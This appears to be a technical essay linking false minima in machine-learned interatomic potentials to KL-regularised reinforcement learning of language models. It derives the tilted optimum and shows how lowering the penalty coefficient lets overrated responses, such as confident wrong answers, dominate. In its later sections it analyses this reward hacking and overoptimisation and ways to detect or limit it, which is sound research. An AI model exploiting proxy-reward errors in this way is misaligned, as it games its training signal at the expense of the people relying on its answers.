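A hole in a learned potential might draw in a neighbouring atom from anywhere within 1 Å but be deep only in the innermost 0.1 Å. The deep part then takes up one thousandth of the sphere's volume. In thermal sampling, the chance of finding the atom there depends on both this small volume and the energy gained, whereas a minimiser that starts anywhere in the sphere ends up in the deep part. A structure search must still reach the sphere at least once, so it can also miss a hole with a very small catchment.

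In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*, minimisation found holes in a learned potential of lead that nested sampling had missed. The potential is a small neural network whose developers built its training set through repeated random structure searches. They started with unrelaxed random structures, then about five times added the structures found by searching with the current version of the potential, along with copies whose atoms were slightly displaced. The training set therefore included many more high-energy structures than those of most potentials.

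The lead project used nested sampling on 30 atoms at a time. The method starts with 480 random configurations. In each round, it deletes the one with the highest enthalpy (energy plus pressure times volume) and adds a random one with lower enthalpy. Each round removes about 0.2% of the remaining volume of configuration space. A run at 10 GPa took 325,000 rounds, which shrank the volume by a factor of about 10²⁹⁴. Because the method tracks the volume at every enthalpy level, a single run gives the partition function at any temperature.

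The thermal results were good. The potential predicted a switch from one close-packed crystal structure to another near the experimental pressure of 13 to 14 GPa, and its melting line agreed reasonably well with earlier work at lower pressures. The unphysically close atoms appeared later, when the researchers relaxed configurations saved at temperatures just below the melting point and lower to identify their crystal structures. These atoms were 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, whereas neighbours in solid lead at ordinary pressure are about 3.5 Å apart.

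The minimiser found holes that the sampler missed because their volume is so small that a sampler at 1,000 K stays out of them. At that temperature, the vibrations of 30 atoms raise the potential energy roughly 3.9 eV above that of the perfect crystal. A hole whose bottom lies 1 eV above the perfect crystal is still 2.9 eV below a typical hot configuration, so a minimiser can move downhill into it.

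The paper on lead concludes that these holes are thermodynamically irrelevant, and that conclusion depends on two facts. The first is that the holes have a very small volume. This would not be enough alone, because with 480 configurations the method can easily miss a region that holds much less than 1/480 of the volume at the level where it splits off from the rest, and a deep enough hole would still dominate at low temperature. The second is that the holes were only local minima, so realistic crystals lie lower and keep their advantage as the temperature falls. A search for the most stable form of lead would therefore still rank a crystal first, although it would waste relaxations on the holes and they would make phases harder to identify.

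The comparison has weaknesses. Because this potential behaves badly at short distances, the sampling started from random structures with no two atoms closer than 3.0 Å, which kept the first configurations well away from the holes. The results also depended on the minimiser, since repeating the relaxations with a different program produced fewer unphysical structures. Perhaps some of the first program's steps were long enough to jump into holes that shorter steps would have avoided.

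The result was different for magnesium, where nested sampling found holes in the potential. Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay (2025), in *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building*, ran it on early versions of the potential at pressures up to 600 GPa. Once a run had found a hole, the low energies there dominated the remaining rounds. Most of the structures in these holes had atoms unphysically close together, as in lead. The lead result therefore depended on the potential as well as on the method, and thermal sampling can find a hole that is deep and wide enough.

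### False minima in small molecules

A search can find unphysical structures even when its moves are gentle. Cărare and colleagues explored their six molecules, which range from ethanol to aspirin, by basin hopping that only rotated parts of a molecule about its bonds, which should never break a bond. With DFT they found 28 minima and 67 transition states between neighbouring minima. All seven learned potentials had unphysical minima, in which a bond had broken or formed or a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. The same search found none with GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate quantum method, which suggests that the learned energies, not the search moves, caused them.

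Ordinary test errors barely reflected this. For aspirin, one MACE model had an average energy error of 2.2 meV on snapshots from molecular dynamics, but 492 meV on configurations along the paths between minima. When Cărare and colleagues added several hundred path configurations to the training set, the error on such configurations fell to 15 meV. The retrained models also reproduced more of the true minima, but they had extra unphysical minima, which suggest that the new data improved the surface in the regions it covered but roughened it elsewhere. All the learned potentials still missed more than half of the true transition states.

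The warning from Cărare and colleagues about enhanced sampling methods, which speed up barrier crossing, holds even though the methods are thermal and the best of them preserve the Boltzmann weights. These methods remove the long waits that keep an ordinary run near its starting point, so a false minimum with substantial weight has a real chance of appearing in the average.

### A scale from dynamics to minimisation

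Sampling and searching therefore differ in degree. A hole with a fraction f of the ordinary volume begins to dominate when its depth reaches kT · ln(1/f). This threshold is proportional to the temperature and falls to zero for a minimiser. The common methods have different thresholds within this range.

| Method | Temperature | What keeps it out of a narrow hole |
|---|---|---|
| Plain molecular dynamics | One fixed value | The hole's small volume, and barriers around it |
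| Replica exchange | Several fixed values, with swaps between copies | The hole's small volume |
| Nested sampling | All values, from one run | The hole's small share of the remaining volume |
| Simulated annealing | Falls towards zero | Small volume at first, then only barriers |
| Direct minimisation | Zero | Only the choice of starting point |

Replica exchange runs copies of a system at different temperatures and swaps structures between them, so the cold copies receive structures from the hot ones, which explore more widely. If every copy follows proper thermal dynamics, each still samples the Boltzmann distribution at its own temperature.

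Basin hopping relaxes each structure before applying its acceptance rule, so the width of a minimum does not affect acceptance. It is therefore not thermal sampling, even though the rule contains kT. Pitfield and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these relaxations, their own search method, REX, which combines replica exchange with basin hopping, does not produce true thermal samples, whatever temperatures it uses.

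Simulated annealing moves along the scale during a single run. In *GO-Diff*, a recent version, Rønne, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025) train a generative model on its own samples, weighted by exp(−E/T), while lowering the temperature T. The samples scatter widely at first and later concentrate in the regions of lowest energy. In a search for a seven-atom platinum cluster on a surface, the basic method succeeded in five of eight runs with 2,560 energy evaluations each, while random search succeeded in one of eight with 10,000. The energies came from a learned potential, and the more reliably a method reaches the learned minimum, the more its result depends on the potential being right at that point.

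### Searching with DFT in the loop

Chemists usually check the output of a search. The simplest way is to relax the final shortlist with DFT, as Marcial and colleagues did. This removes false candidates, but it can recover the true minimum only if the learned potential left it on the list. Many groups therefore run DFT during the search and refit the potential as they go.

Bisbo and Hammer (2021), in *Global optimization of atomistic structure enhanced by machine learning*, describe one such loop, called GOFEE. It fits a model to a few random structures with known DFT energies, uses the model to relax a batch of new candidates, sends the most promising one to DFT, adds the result to the data and refits. To choose the candidate it minimises

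predicted energy − κ · (estimated uncertainty)

with κ usually set to 2. At first sight this is reckless, since it steers the search towards structures about which the model knows little. But each choice leads to a DFT calculation, so an underestimated structure gets a corrected energy and loses its appeal in the next round. Without the uncertainty term, errors in the other direction would be harder to fix. A good structure with an overestimated energy would rarely reach the top of the list, and DFT would never get to correct it.

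GOFEE also starts from a built-in repulsion between atoms. Bisbo and Hammer found that without this repulsion, more of the early search goes to structures with unreasonably short bonds.

Pitfield and colleagues apply the same idea to universal potentials. They leave the original potential unchanged and add a correction fitted to the differences between the potential's energies and DFT energies. They compared four search methods on the silver sulfide clusters, making 25 attempts per method on each cluster, or 100 for random search. Each attempt had 48 hours on ten processor cores.

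| Method | When it calls DFT | Success, 24 atoms | Success, 36 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | After every relaxation | 0% | Not tried |
| Basin hopping | After every relaxation | About 65% | 4% |
| GOFEE | Every round, for the best candidate | About 75% | 4% |
| REX | Every 30 to 50 rounds, for 5 structures | 100% | Over 80% |

The REX method runs ten searches in parallel, so it sends only about one in every 60 to 100 relaxed structures to DFT, but it still did best. For the 36-atom cluster, it succeeded more than 80% of the time with each of the three universal potentials, although all three had the wrong minimum before correction. The quality of the starting potential mattered more in a harder problem, a rearranged silver surface with sulfur on it. Searches starting from the two MACE potentials succeeded in about 90% of attempts within 172 hours, compared with 65% for CHGNet,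 an older potential. A correction fitted to 200 structures from one earlier search shortened the average time to a solution by up to a day.

These results suggest that a modest number of well-chosen reference calculations can correct a potential in the regions that matter for a search. The results cover one family of materials, and a search counted as successful if it reached the lowest-energy structure found by any of the searches, since nobody knows the true minimum for certain.

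*Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (Parackal, Armiento and Trybel, 2026) cites several discovery projects in which a learned potential relaxed a crystal into a structure so unphysical that the DFT calculation failed to converge. A failed calculation adds no training data, so the loop has to stop the search before the structure becomes that unphysical.

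A structure search can detect likely errors by monitoring a committee of potentials fitted to the same data and stopping where their predictions diverge. Hessmann and colleagues halt each relaxation when the spread in predicted forces becomes too large relative to the forces themselves. They then run DFT on some of the structures that seem likely to relax to low energies, refit the committee and resume. In their tests on small crystals, this reduced the computation needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

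Fletcher and colleagues used a similar cutoff to keep their magnesium sampling out of holes. They first sampled 1,100 structures with a simple hand-built potential and fitted a learned potential to the DFT results. In the next round, they rejected any move that took the committee's disagreement above 62.5 meV per atom, and stopped a run when nearly all its configurations were stuck near that limit. This round contributed only 39 structures, the final one from each run. They then refitted the potential and sampled again, which added 2,801 more.

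In the second of these sampling rounds, Fletcher and colleagues switched off the cutoff as a test, and the sampling reached structures on which the committee disagreed by up to 10 eV per atom. With the cutoff on, the structures stayed physical and DFT could handle them. After the next refit they removed the cutoff altogether, and the disagreement peaked at about 0.1 eV per atom. Later rounds revealed no more holes, and the final database held 8,230 structures. Fletcher and colleagues say this does not guarantee that none remain, because a larger system, a finer sampling run or a more flexible model might still uncover others.

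A committee also misses errors that its members share. Liu and colleagues tested this with three universal potentials of different designs. For a range of crystals, each potential predicted whether a small displacement in a given direction would raise the energy, meaning the structure is stable in that direction, or lower it, meaning it is unstable. When two potentials predicted stability and the third instability, DFT matched the majority in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted instability and the third stability, DFT matched the majority in only 5 of 56. In a separate count of unanimous predictions, all 15 predictions of stability were right, but only 5 of 14 predictions of instability were. In directions where the potentials wrongly agree, a relaxation can reach a false minimum, and a cutoff based on disagreement would not stop the search.

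The proposed remedy is to check each predicted instability with DFT. Two calculations, with the atoms displaced slightly forwards and backwards, are enough to show whether the instability is real. In a new set of 12 predicted instabilities, nine failed this test. The test cannot replace a full relaxation. In one case, DFT showed no instability at the starting point, but a larger displacement in the same direction led to a separate, genuine minimum.

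## In what sense is the KL-regularised optimum a Boltzmann distribution?

Structure search and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty both look for a single best solution. With the penalty, the optimum is the Boltzmann distribution mentioned earlier, with β in place of kT.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, training aims to maximise

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) · r(y) − β · sum over y of π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

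where r(y) is the proxy reward of response y. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, find the optimum by rearranging this expression. Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · sum over y of π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The square brackets now contain a positive weight for each response. These weights do not generally add up to 1, so they need dividing by their sum, Z. The result is the tilted distribution:

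π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z = sum over y of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Putting Z · π*(y) in place of the brackets gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The divergence in this last line is between the policy and the tilted distribution, not between the policy and the reference policy. β · log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The highest possible value of J is therefore β · log Z, and only the tilted distribution reaches it.

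Another derivation starts from the fact that, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. This requires

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

to have the same value for every response, and solving for π(y) gives the tilted distribution again. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* derives the optimum in this way and lists the conditions. β must be positive, the reward must have an upper limit, and the policy may only write responses that the reference policy could also write.

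Korbak and colleagues set out the result for language models in 2022, but the mathematics is much older. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the tilted form to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. Control theorists also arrived at it. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov penalised a controller for the KL divergence between the system's behaviour with and without control, and found an exact formula for the best controls. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, recast a class of control problems as minimising a KL divergence, which turned the search for the best controls into a problem of statistical inference.

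Korbak and colleagues also treat the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the tilted distribution is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the tilted distribution is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the weight is the square of that probability, as if two independent judges had both judged the text inoffensive. When β is small, an error in the reward amounts to misleading evidence counted many times.

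### The objective as a free energy

In physics, the free energy of a distribution over states is its average energy minus kT times its entropy, which measures how widely the distribution is spread. The Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy of all distributions, −kT · log Z. If energy is negative reward, −J has the same structure:

−J(π) = average energy + β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL term corresponds to the entropy term in the free energy used in physics. Entropy is highest when a distribution is uniform over all states, whereas the KL term is lowest when the policy matches the reference policy. If the reference policy gave equal probability to each of M responses, −J would equal the free energy plus a constant, β · log M.

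*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes this quantity as the difference in free energy between a system before and after a reward acts on it. As long as training raises J, it lowers this free energy towards −β · log Z. The remaining gap is β · KL(π, π*). It does not follow that policy gradients close this gap completely.

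Ortega and Braun use a gas molecule in a box to explain why information requires work. Squeezing the molecule into a fraction f of the box at constant temperature takes work of kT · log(1/f). The KL penalty has the same form, with β in place of kT. Suppose the reference policy gives a set of responses total probability f. A policy that writes only these responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/f) from the reference policy, so its penalty is β · log(1/f). For f = 1/1000, the penalty is about 6.9β.

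The same expression gave the depth at which a narrow hole begins to dominate a simulation, kT · ln(1/f). For a language model, f is the reference probability of a group of overrated responses, and the group outweighs the ordinary responses once its proxy reward exceeds theirs by about β · ln(1/f).

| Molecular simulation | KL-regularised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Arrangement of atoms | Response to a prompt |
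| Energy | Negative proxy reward |
| kT | Penalty coefficient β |
| Share of the configuration volume | Probability under the reference policy |
| Boltzmann distribution | Tilted distribution |
| Lowest free energy, −kT · log Z | Highest objective with its sign reversed, −β · log Z |
| Learned energy minus DFT energy | Gold reward minus proxy reward |
| Hole | Rare response with far too high a proxy reward |

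The row for errors reverses the order of subtraction for rewards because reward corresponds to negative energy. A hole has a learned energy below its DFT energy, and an overrated response has a gold reward below its proxy reward, so the difference is negative in both cases. With these substitutions, the density ratio for potentials also applies to responses. If a response's proxy reward is too high by e relative to the others, its relative probability is multiplied by exp(e/β).

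### The odds between two responses

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how concentrated the optimum can be. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the better-scoring response is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely at the optimum, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The optimum is still a Boltzmann distribution, but its temperature is so low that sampling from it practically maximises reward. The optimum is equally sensitive to errors in the reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to image generators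 and points out that if the proxy reward ranks two images in the wrong order, the optimum can favour the worse one.

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the optimum keeps their reference odds at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this matters for automatic checkers, which usually give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. If the reference policy produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimum does too. Lowering β makes both solutions more common but leaves their ratio at 15 to 1.

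The same property limits the damage from a faulty checker. Suppose that the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer that passes the check 1% of the time, and fails the check otherwise. Among answers that pass, correct ones remain ten times as likely as wrong ones at every β. As β falls towards zero, wrong answers that pass rise from 1% of all responses towards a limit of 9.1%, or one in eleven. A graded score has no such limit, because an overrated response can score higher than every good one.

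GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that removes the preference for common solutions. It adjusts the rewards of all responses that score above a threshold, favouring those that are rarer under the reference policy, so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. This produces more varied answers, but it would also promote rare wrong answers that pass the check, and the ceiling in the example would no longer hold.

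When rewards differ, β decides between a common response and a better-scoring rare one. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, while the rare one had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

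### Three responses at two values of β

Suppose a model can answer a question in only three ways. A is short and correct, B is correct and better explained, and C is long, confident and wrong. The reference policy rarely produces C, but the proxy reward for C is too high.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Weight at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.25 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
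|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0.700 | 44.8% | 0.70 | 1.5% |
| B | 29% | 1 | 0.788 | 50.5% | 15.83 | 34.2% |
| C | 1% | 2 | 0.074 | 4.7% | 29.81 | 64.3% |
| Sum (Z) | | | 1.562 | | 46.34 | |

At β = 1, the penalty prevents most of the shift towards C, although C is still nearly five times as common as before. At β = 0.25, C makes up almost two thirds of the responses. B and C are equally likely at β = 1/log(29), or about 0.30.

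At β = 1, the untrained reference policy scores 0.31, its average reward, because its KL penalty is zero. By the free-energy identity, the tilted distribution scores log(1.562), or 0.446. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(100), or 4.6, for a score of −2.6, far worse than the untrained policy. At β = 0.25, always writing C scores 0.85, not far below the optimum of 0.96. When β is small, a policy that has collapsed onto one overrated response therefore scores close to the optimum.

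If C's correct reward were the same as A's, its correct share would be one seventieth of A's at any β. The two-point error multiplies that ratio by 7.4 at β = 1 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.25.

### Reweighting

The reweighting that chemists apply to potentials can also estimate the tilted distribution, without any training. To get DFT averages from a simulation on a learned potential, a chemist runs one DFT calculation per snapshot and gives each snapshot the weight

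exp( (learned energy − DFT energy) / kT )

which makes up for the potential having visited it too often or too rarely. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives its share of the average. Neither partition function is needed, because both cancel in the division. Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling.

For a language model, the samples come from the reference policy and each response has weight exp(r/β). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, analyse a version of this called soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and the method becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero with n fixed.

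Reweighting works badly when the two distributions overlap little. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, C should make up 64% of the output, but the reference policy produces it only once in 100 responses. A batch of 20 samples has an 82% chance of containing no C, in which case the estimate of C's share is zero. If the batch contains one C, six Bs and 13 As, the C has about 90% of the weight.

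The entropy of the weights measures this problem. Phan and colleagues study the quantity

log n − (entropy of the normalised weights)

which approaches the KL divergence of the target from the reference policy as n grows. It follows that n samples are worth about n · exp(−KL) independent draws from the target. In the three-response example, the divergence is 0.15 nats at β = 1 and 2.68 nats at β = 0.25, so 1,000 reference samples are worth about 860 draws in the first case and 70 in the second. At 20 nats, it would take nearly 500 million samples to get the equivalent of one draw.

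The same limit applies to simulations. If a potential's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 meV for the whole system, reweighting to DFT at 300 K keeps about 74% of the samples' value. At 100 meV, it keeps about 0.06%.

The tilted distribution's divergence from the reference policy depends on both β and which responses the reward favours. Phan and colleagues computed this divergence exactly for a toy model with eight possible outputs. It became much larger when they moved the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones, keeping the range of rewards fixed. They also prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference policy than the tilted distribution is, for any number of samples. With few samples, soft best-of-n often misses rare overrated responses, so its output can be safer than that of the distribution it is meant to approximate.

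Hwang and colleagues use a step-by-step form of reweighting to steer AI agents whose parameters they cannot change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, and a separate model predicts how much reward each copy will eventually earn. At set points, they drop copies with low weights and duplicate those with high weights. Because this method needs no change to the agent's parameters, the Boltzmann form must therefore come from the objective rather than from any training algorithm. In simulated tasks that included online shopping and science experiments, the method did better than prompting alone, and as they added copies it also outperformed GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method. In these experiments, however, they keep only the best attempt from each run, so the full procedure is a maximiser rather than a sampler.

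### Where the correspondence is loose

The temperature of the real system fixes kT. A chemist who wants to know how water behaves at 300 K has to use a kT of 0.026 eV and can judge a potential's errors against that value. By contrast, developers choose β and can lower it to get a higher reward. Rewards also lack a natural unit, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

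A reward model fitted to human comparisons has a unit of sorts, because under the usual assumption about raters, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2. Chennakesavalu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment*, describe this assumption as a Boltzmann ranking of pairs. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the raters' odds, so a 73% preference becomes a factor of about 22,000.

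The starting measure also differs. In physics it is volume, which gives equal weight to equal-sized regions of the space of atomic arrangements. In reinforcement learning it is the reference policy, a trained model that gives more probability to fluent, sensible text. High temperatures therefore have opposite effects in the two fields. A very hot simulation spreads over all possible arrangements, including those with atoms pressed together, which is why the copper potential failed at 2,500 K. With a very large β, the policy approaches the reference policy and produces ordinary text.

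Chennakesavalu and colleagues, who are chemists, separate the two effects by giving entropy and the pull of the reference policy their own weights. If τ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on the KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+τ)) · exp( r(y)/(β+τ) )

This is the usual tilted distribution when τ = 0, and a physicist's Boltzmann distribution over text, with no reference policy, when β = 0. In an experiment with the β = 0 case on a small model that writes molecules as strings of characters, the molecules shifted towards the target properties and stayed diverse, and an appreciable share remained chemically valid. The original model still influenced the result because it generated the training samples.

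Each prompt also has its own Z, so a set of prompts is like a set of separate systems at the same temperature. A simulation can move nearly all its weight into one hole, but the policy cannot move probability from one prompt to another. A reward model that overrates every answer to a question by the same amount therefore does no harm at the optimum. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show the reverse side of this. The optimal policy reveals the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, because

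r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · log( [π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] / [π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)] )

but it does not reveal whether the answers to one prompt score higher than those to another. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this formula.

β is different from the "temperature" T that users of language models can adjust. As the model writes, that setting raises the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, without using any reward. Wang and colleagues use separate parameters for the two effects, one to sharpen the reference model and one to tilt it towards reward.

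In the three-response example, the two kinds of cooling have opposite effects on C. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the probability of C from 4.7% to 64%. If each response were a single token, halving the writing temperature of the β = 1 policy would square and renormalise its probabilities, and C would fall from 4.7% to 0.5% because it is already rare under that policy.

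## What does treating the penalty coefficient as a temperature predict?

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 changed the overrated response C from rare to the most common. The same calculation works for any set of responses and gives the gold reward at every β in between. Its predictions hold for a policy that matches the tilted distribution exactly, which real training may not achieve.

### How gold reward changes as β falls

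Suppose a developer raises 1/β by a tiny amount. Each response's weight then grows by a factor that increases with its proxy reward r. After dividing by the new Z, the probability of a response y changes at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − ⟨r⟩ )

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the current tilted distribution. Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying by the gold reward g(y) and summing over all responses gives

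rate of change of ⟨g⟩ as 1/β rises = ⟨g·r⟩ − ⟨g⟩·⟨r⟩ = Cov(g, r)

If g is the proxy reward, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward can only rise as β falls. In physics, the same identity makes a system's heat capacity proportional to the variance of its energy. The average gold reward is not guaranteed to rise, and overoptimisation starts at the β where the covariance between gold and proxy reward turns negative.

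The three-response example has a simple turning point. Let B have a gold reward of 1, and let A and C both have 0, so that C's proxy reward of 2 is entirely an error. The covariance works out as

P(B) · ( P(A) − P(C) )

so gold reward rises while A is more common than C, and falls afterwards. The average gold reward is 0.29 under the reference policy and 0.50 at β = 1. It peaks at 0.63 at β = 0.47 and drops to 0.34 at β = 0.25.

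The correlation between gold and proxy reward in this example is 0.91 under the reference policy, so it can't be used to predict the later fall in gold reward. The formula uses the covariance under the tilted distribution, and a response that makes up 1% of the reference policy's output hardly affects the correlation under that policy. The example with three acceptabilities in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows the same pattern. Its proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the correlation starts at 0.88. The covariance turns negative near β = 0.035, when the worst response has grown from 2% to only about 7% of the output. Gold reward can therefore peak long before a bad response dominates the output.

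*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a proxy reward can correlate well with the true reward on human driving, because human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a motorway's on-ramp. A policy that optimises the proxy does stop there, and the correlation breaks down.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the point where the covariance reaches zero as a stopping rule. For soft best-of-n, their algorithm uses a sample of responses with both gold and proxy scores to solve for the β at which this happens. In one test, the proxy agreed with the gold reward except on the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relation. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the tuned β achieved about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

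Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which is too strong. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, gold rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻³ : e⁻⁹ : e⁻¹⁸. The average gold reward is 0.05 under the reference policy, 0.69 at β = 0.22, 0.31 at β = 0.13 and 0.95 at β = 0.083, so it turns twice. The theorem does hold if gold reward rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. Otherwise, a developer who finds one peak cannot be sure that it is the highest.

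The covariance also gives the return on each nat of KL divergence. As 1/β rises, the divergence from the reference policy grows at the rate Var(r)/β. Dividing one rate by the other gives

gold reward gained per extra nat = β · Cov(g, r) / Var(r)

The fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts gold reward from proxy reward across the policy's current responses. The return therefore shrinks as β falls, even if the slope stays the same, but it becomes a loss only if the slope changes sign. Raising β slows the movement without changing its direction. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about a set of hard cases, where controlling the temperature limits how fast probability moves into the set but cannot guarantee that it moves out.

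### Gaussian errors

The slope never changes if gold and proxy reward have a joint Gaussian distribution under the reference policy. Let the proxy reward have mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying its bell curve by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

exp( −(r − μ)² / 2σ² ) · exp( r/β ) ∝ exp( −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / 2σ² )

which is the same bell curve moved up by σ²/β. Its width stays the same, and so does the relation between gold and proxy reward. If their covariance under the reference policy is c, then

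proxy gain = σ²/β

gold gain = c/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, c is the variance of the gold reward, which is positive. Gold reward then keeps rising as β falls, however large the noise is.

What the noise does is make each unit of gold reward cost more divergence. Suppose the gold reward and the noise both have variance 1, so σ² = 2. At β = 0.5 the gold gain is 2 and the policy has moved 4 nats from the reference policy. An error-free reward would give the same gold gain at the same β after only 2 nats. With 4 nats to spend, it would give 2.8. In general,

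gold gain = ρ · (standard deviation of gold reward) · √(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward. Noise of this kind lowers the return on optimisation by the factor ρ but never reverses it.

The square root matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, before gold reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how long such growth can last when the proxy comes from a limited number of comparisons. They model gold rewards as independent Gaussian values and prove that no policy with a divergence of K nats, trained on M comparisons, can gain more than

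σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which response is best. The limit grows very slowly with data. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.4.

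Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and applied both best-of-n and exact tilting to these pools. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the peak gold reward was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a linear fit in √M and 0.571 for one in M. A linear fit in log M did almost as well, at 0.990, so for that proxy the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the specific form √(log M). Results under tilting were nearly identical.

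Their theory explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it would fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best estimate of gold reward that can be made from the comparisons, and a policy that optimises this estimate does not lose gold reward on average.

A finite number of responses also limits how far the divergence can follow the Gaussian formula. Tilting a pool of 8,192 equally weighted responses cannot produce a divergence above log(8,192), or 9.0 nats. The Gaussian formula reaches that value at β = σ/4.2, where most of the weight is on a few top-scoring responses. Physicists call this concentration freezing in a model of disordered magnets with random energies.

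The promise of endless improvement also requires the noise to be equally wide for good and bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats right and wrong answers as two groups, each with Gaussian proxy rewards. If the wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, accuracy under best-of-n first rises and then falls. The turnover comes at roughly

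n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, that is only about 7 responses. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it is about 3,000.

Tilting has the same weakness. If half the reference policy's answers are right and the standard deviations are again 1 and 1.5, accuracy rises to a peak of 60% as β falls to 1.25, then drops to 50% at β = 0.625 and about 0.25% at β = 0.25. The proxy reward is Gaussian within each group, but gold and proxy reward are not jointly Gaussian, which is enough to reverse the gain.

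### One bad response

A single bad response can produce a much more sudden fall. Suppose ordinary responses have Gaussian proxy rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and their gold rewards equal their proxy rewards. One other response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of 0. The total weight of the ordinary responses is exp(1/(2β²)), and the weight of the bad one is 10⁻⁹ · exp(10/β).

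| β | Share of the bad response | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.426 | 50% | 6.2 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 8.2 | 0.6 | 15.9 |
| 0.333 | 99.2% | 9.9 | 0.03 | 20.5 |

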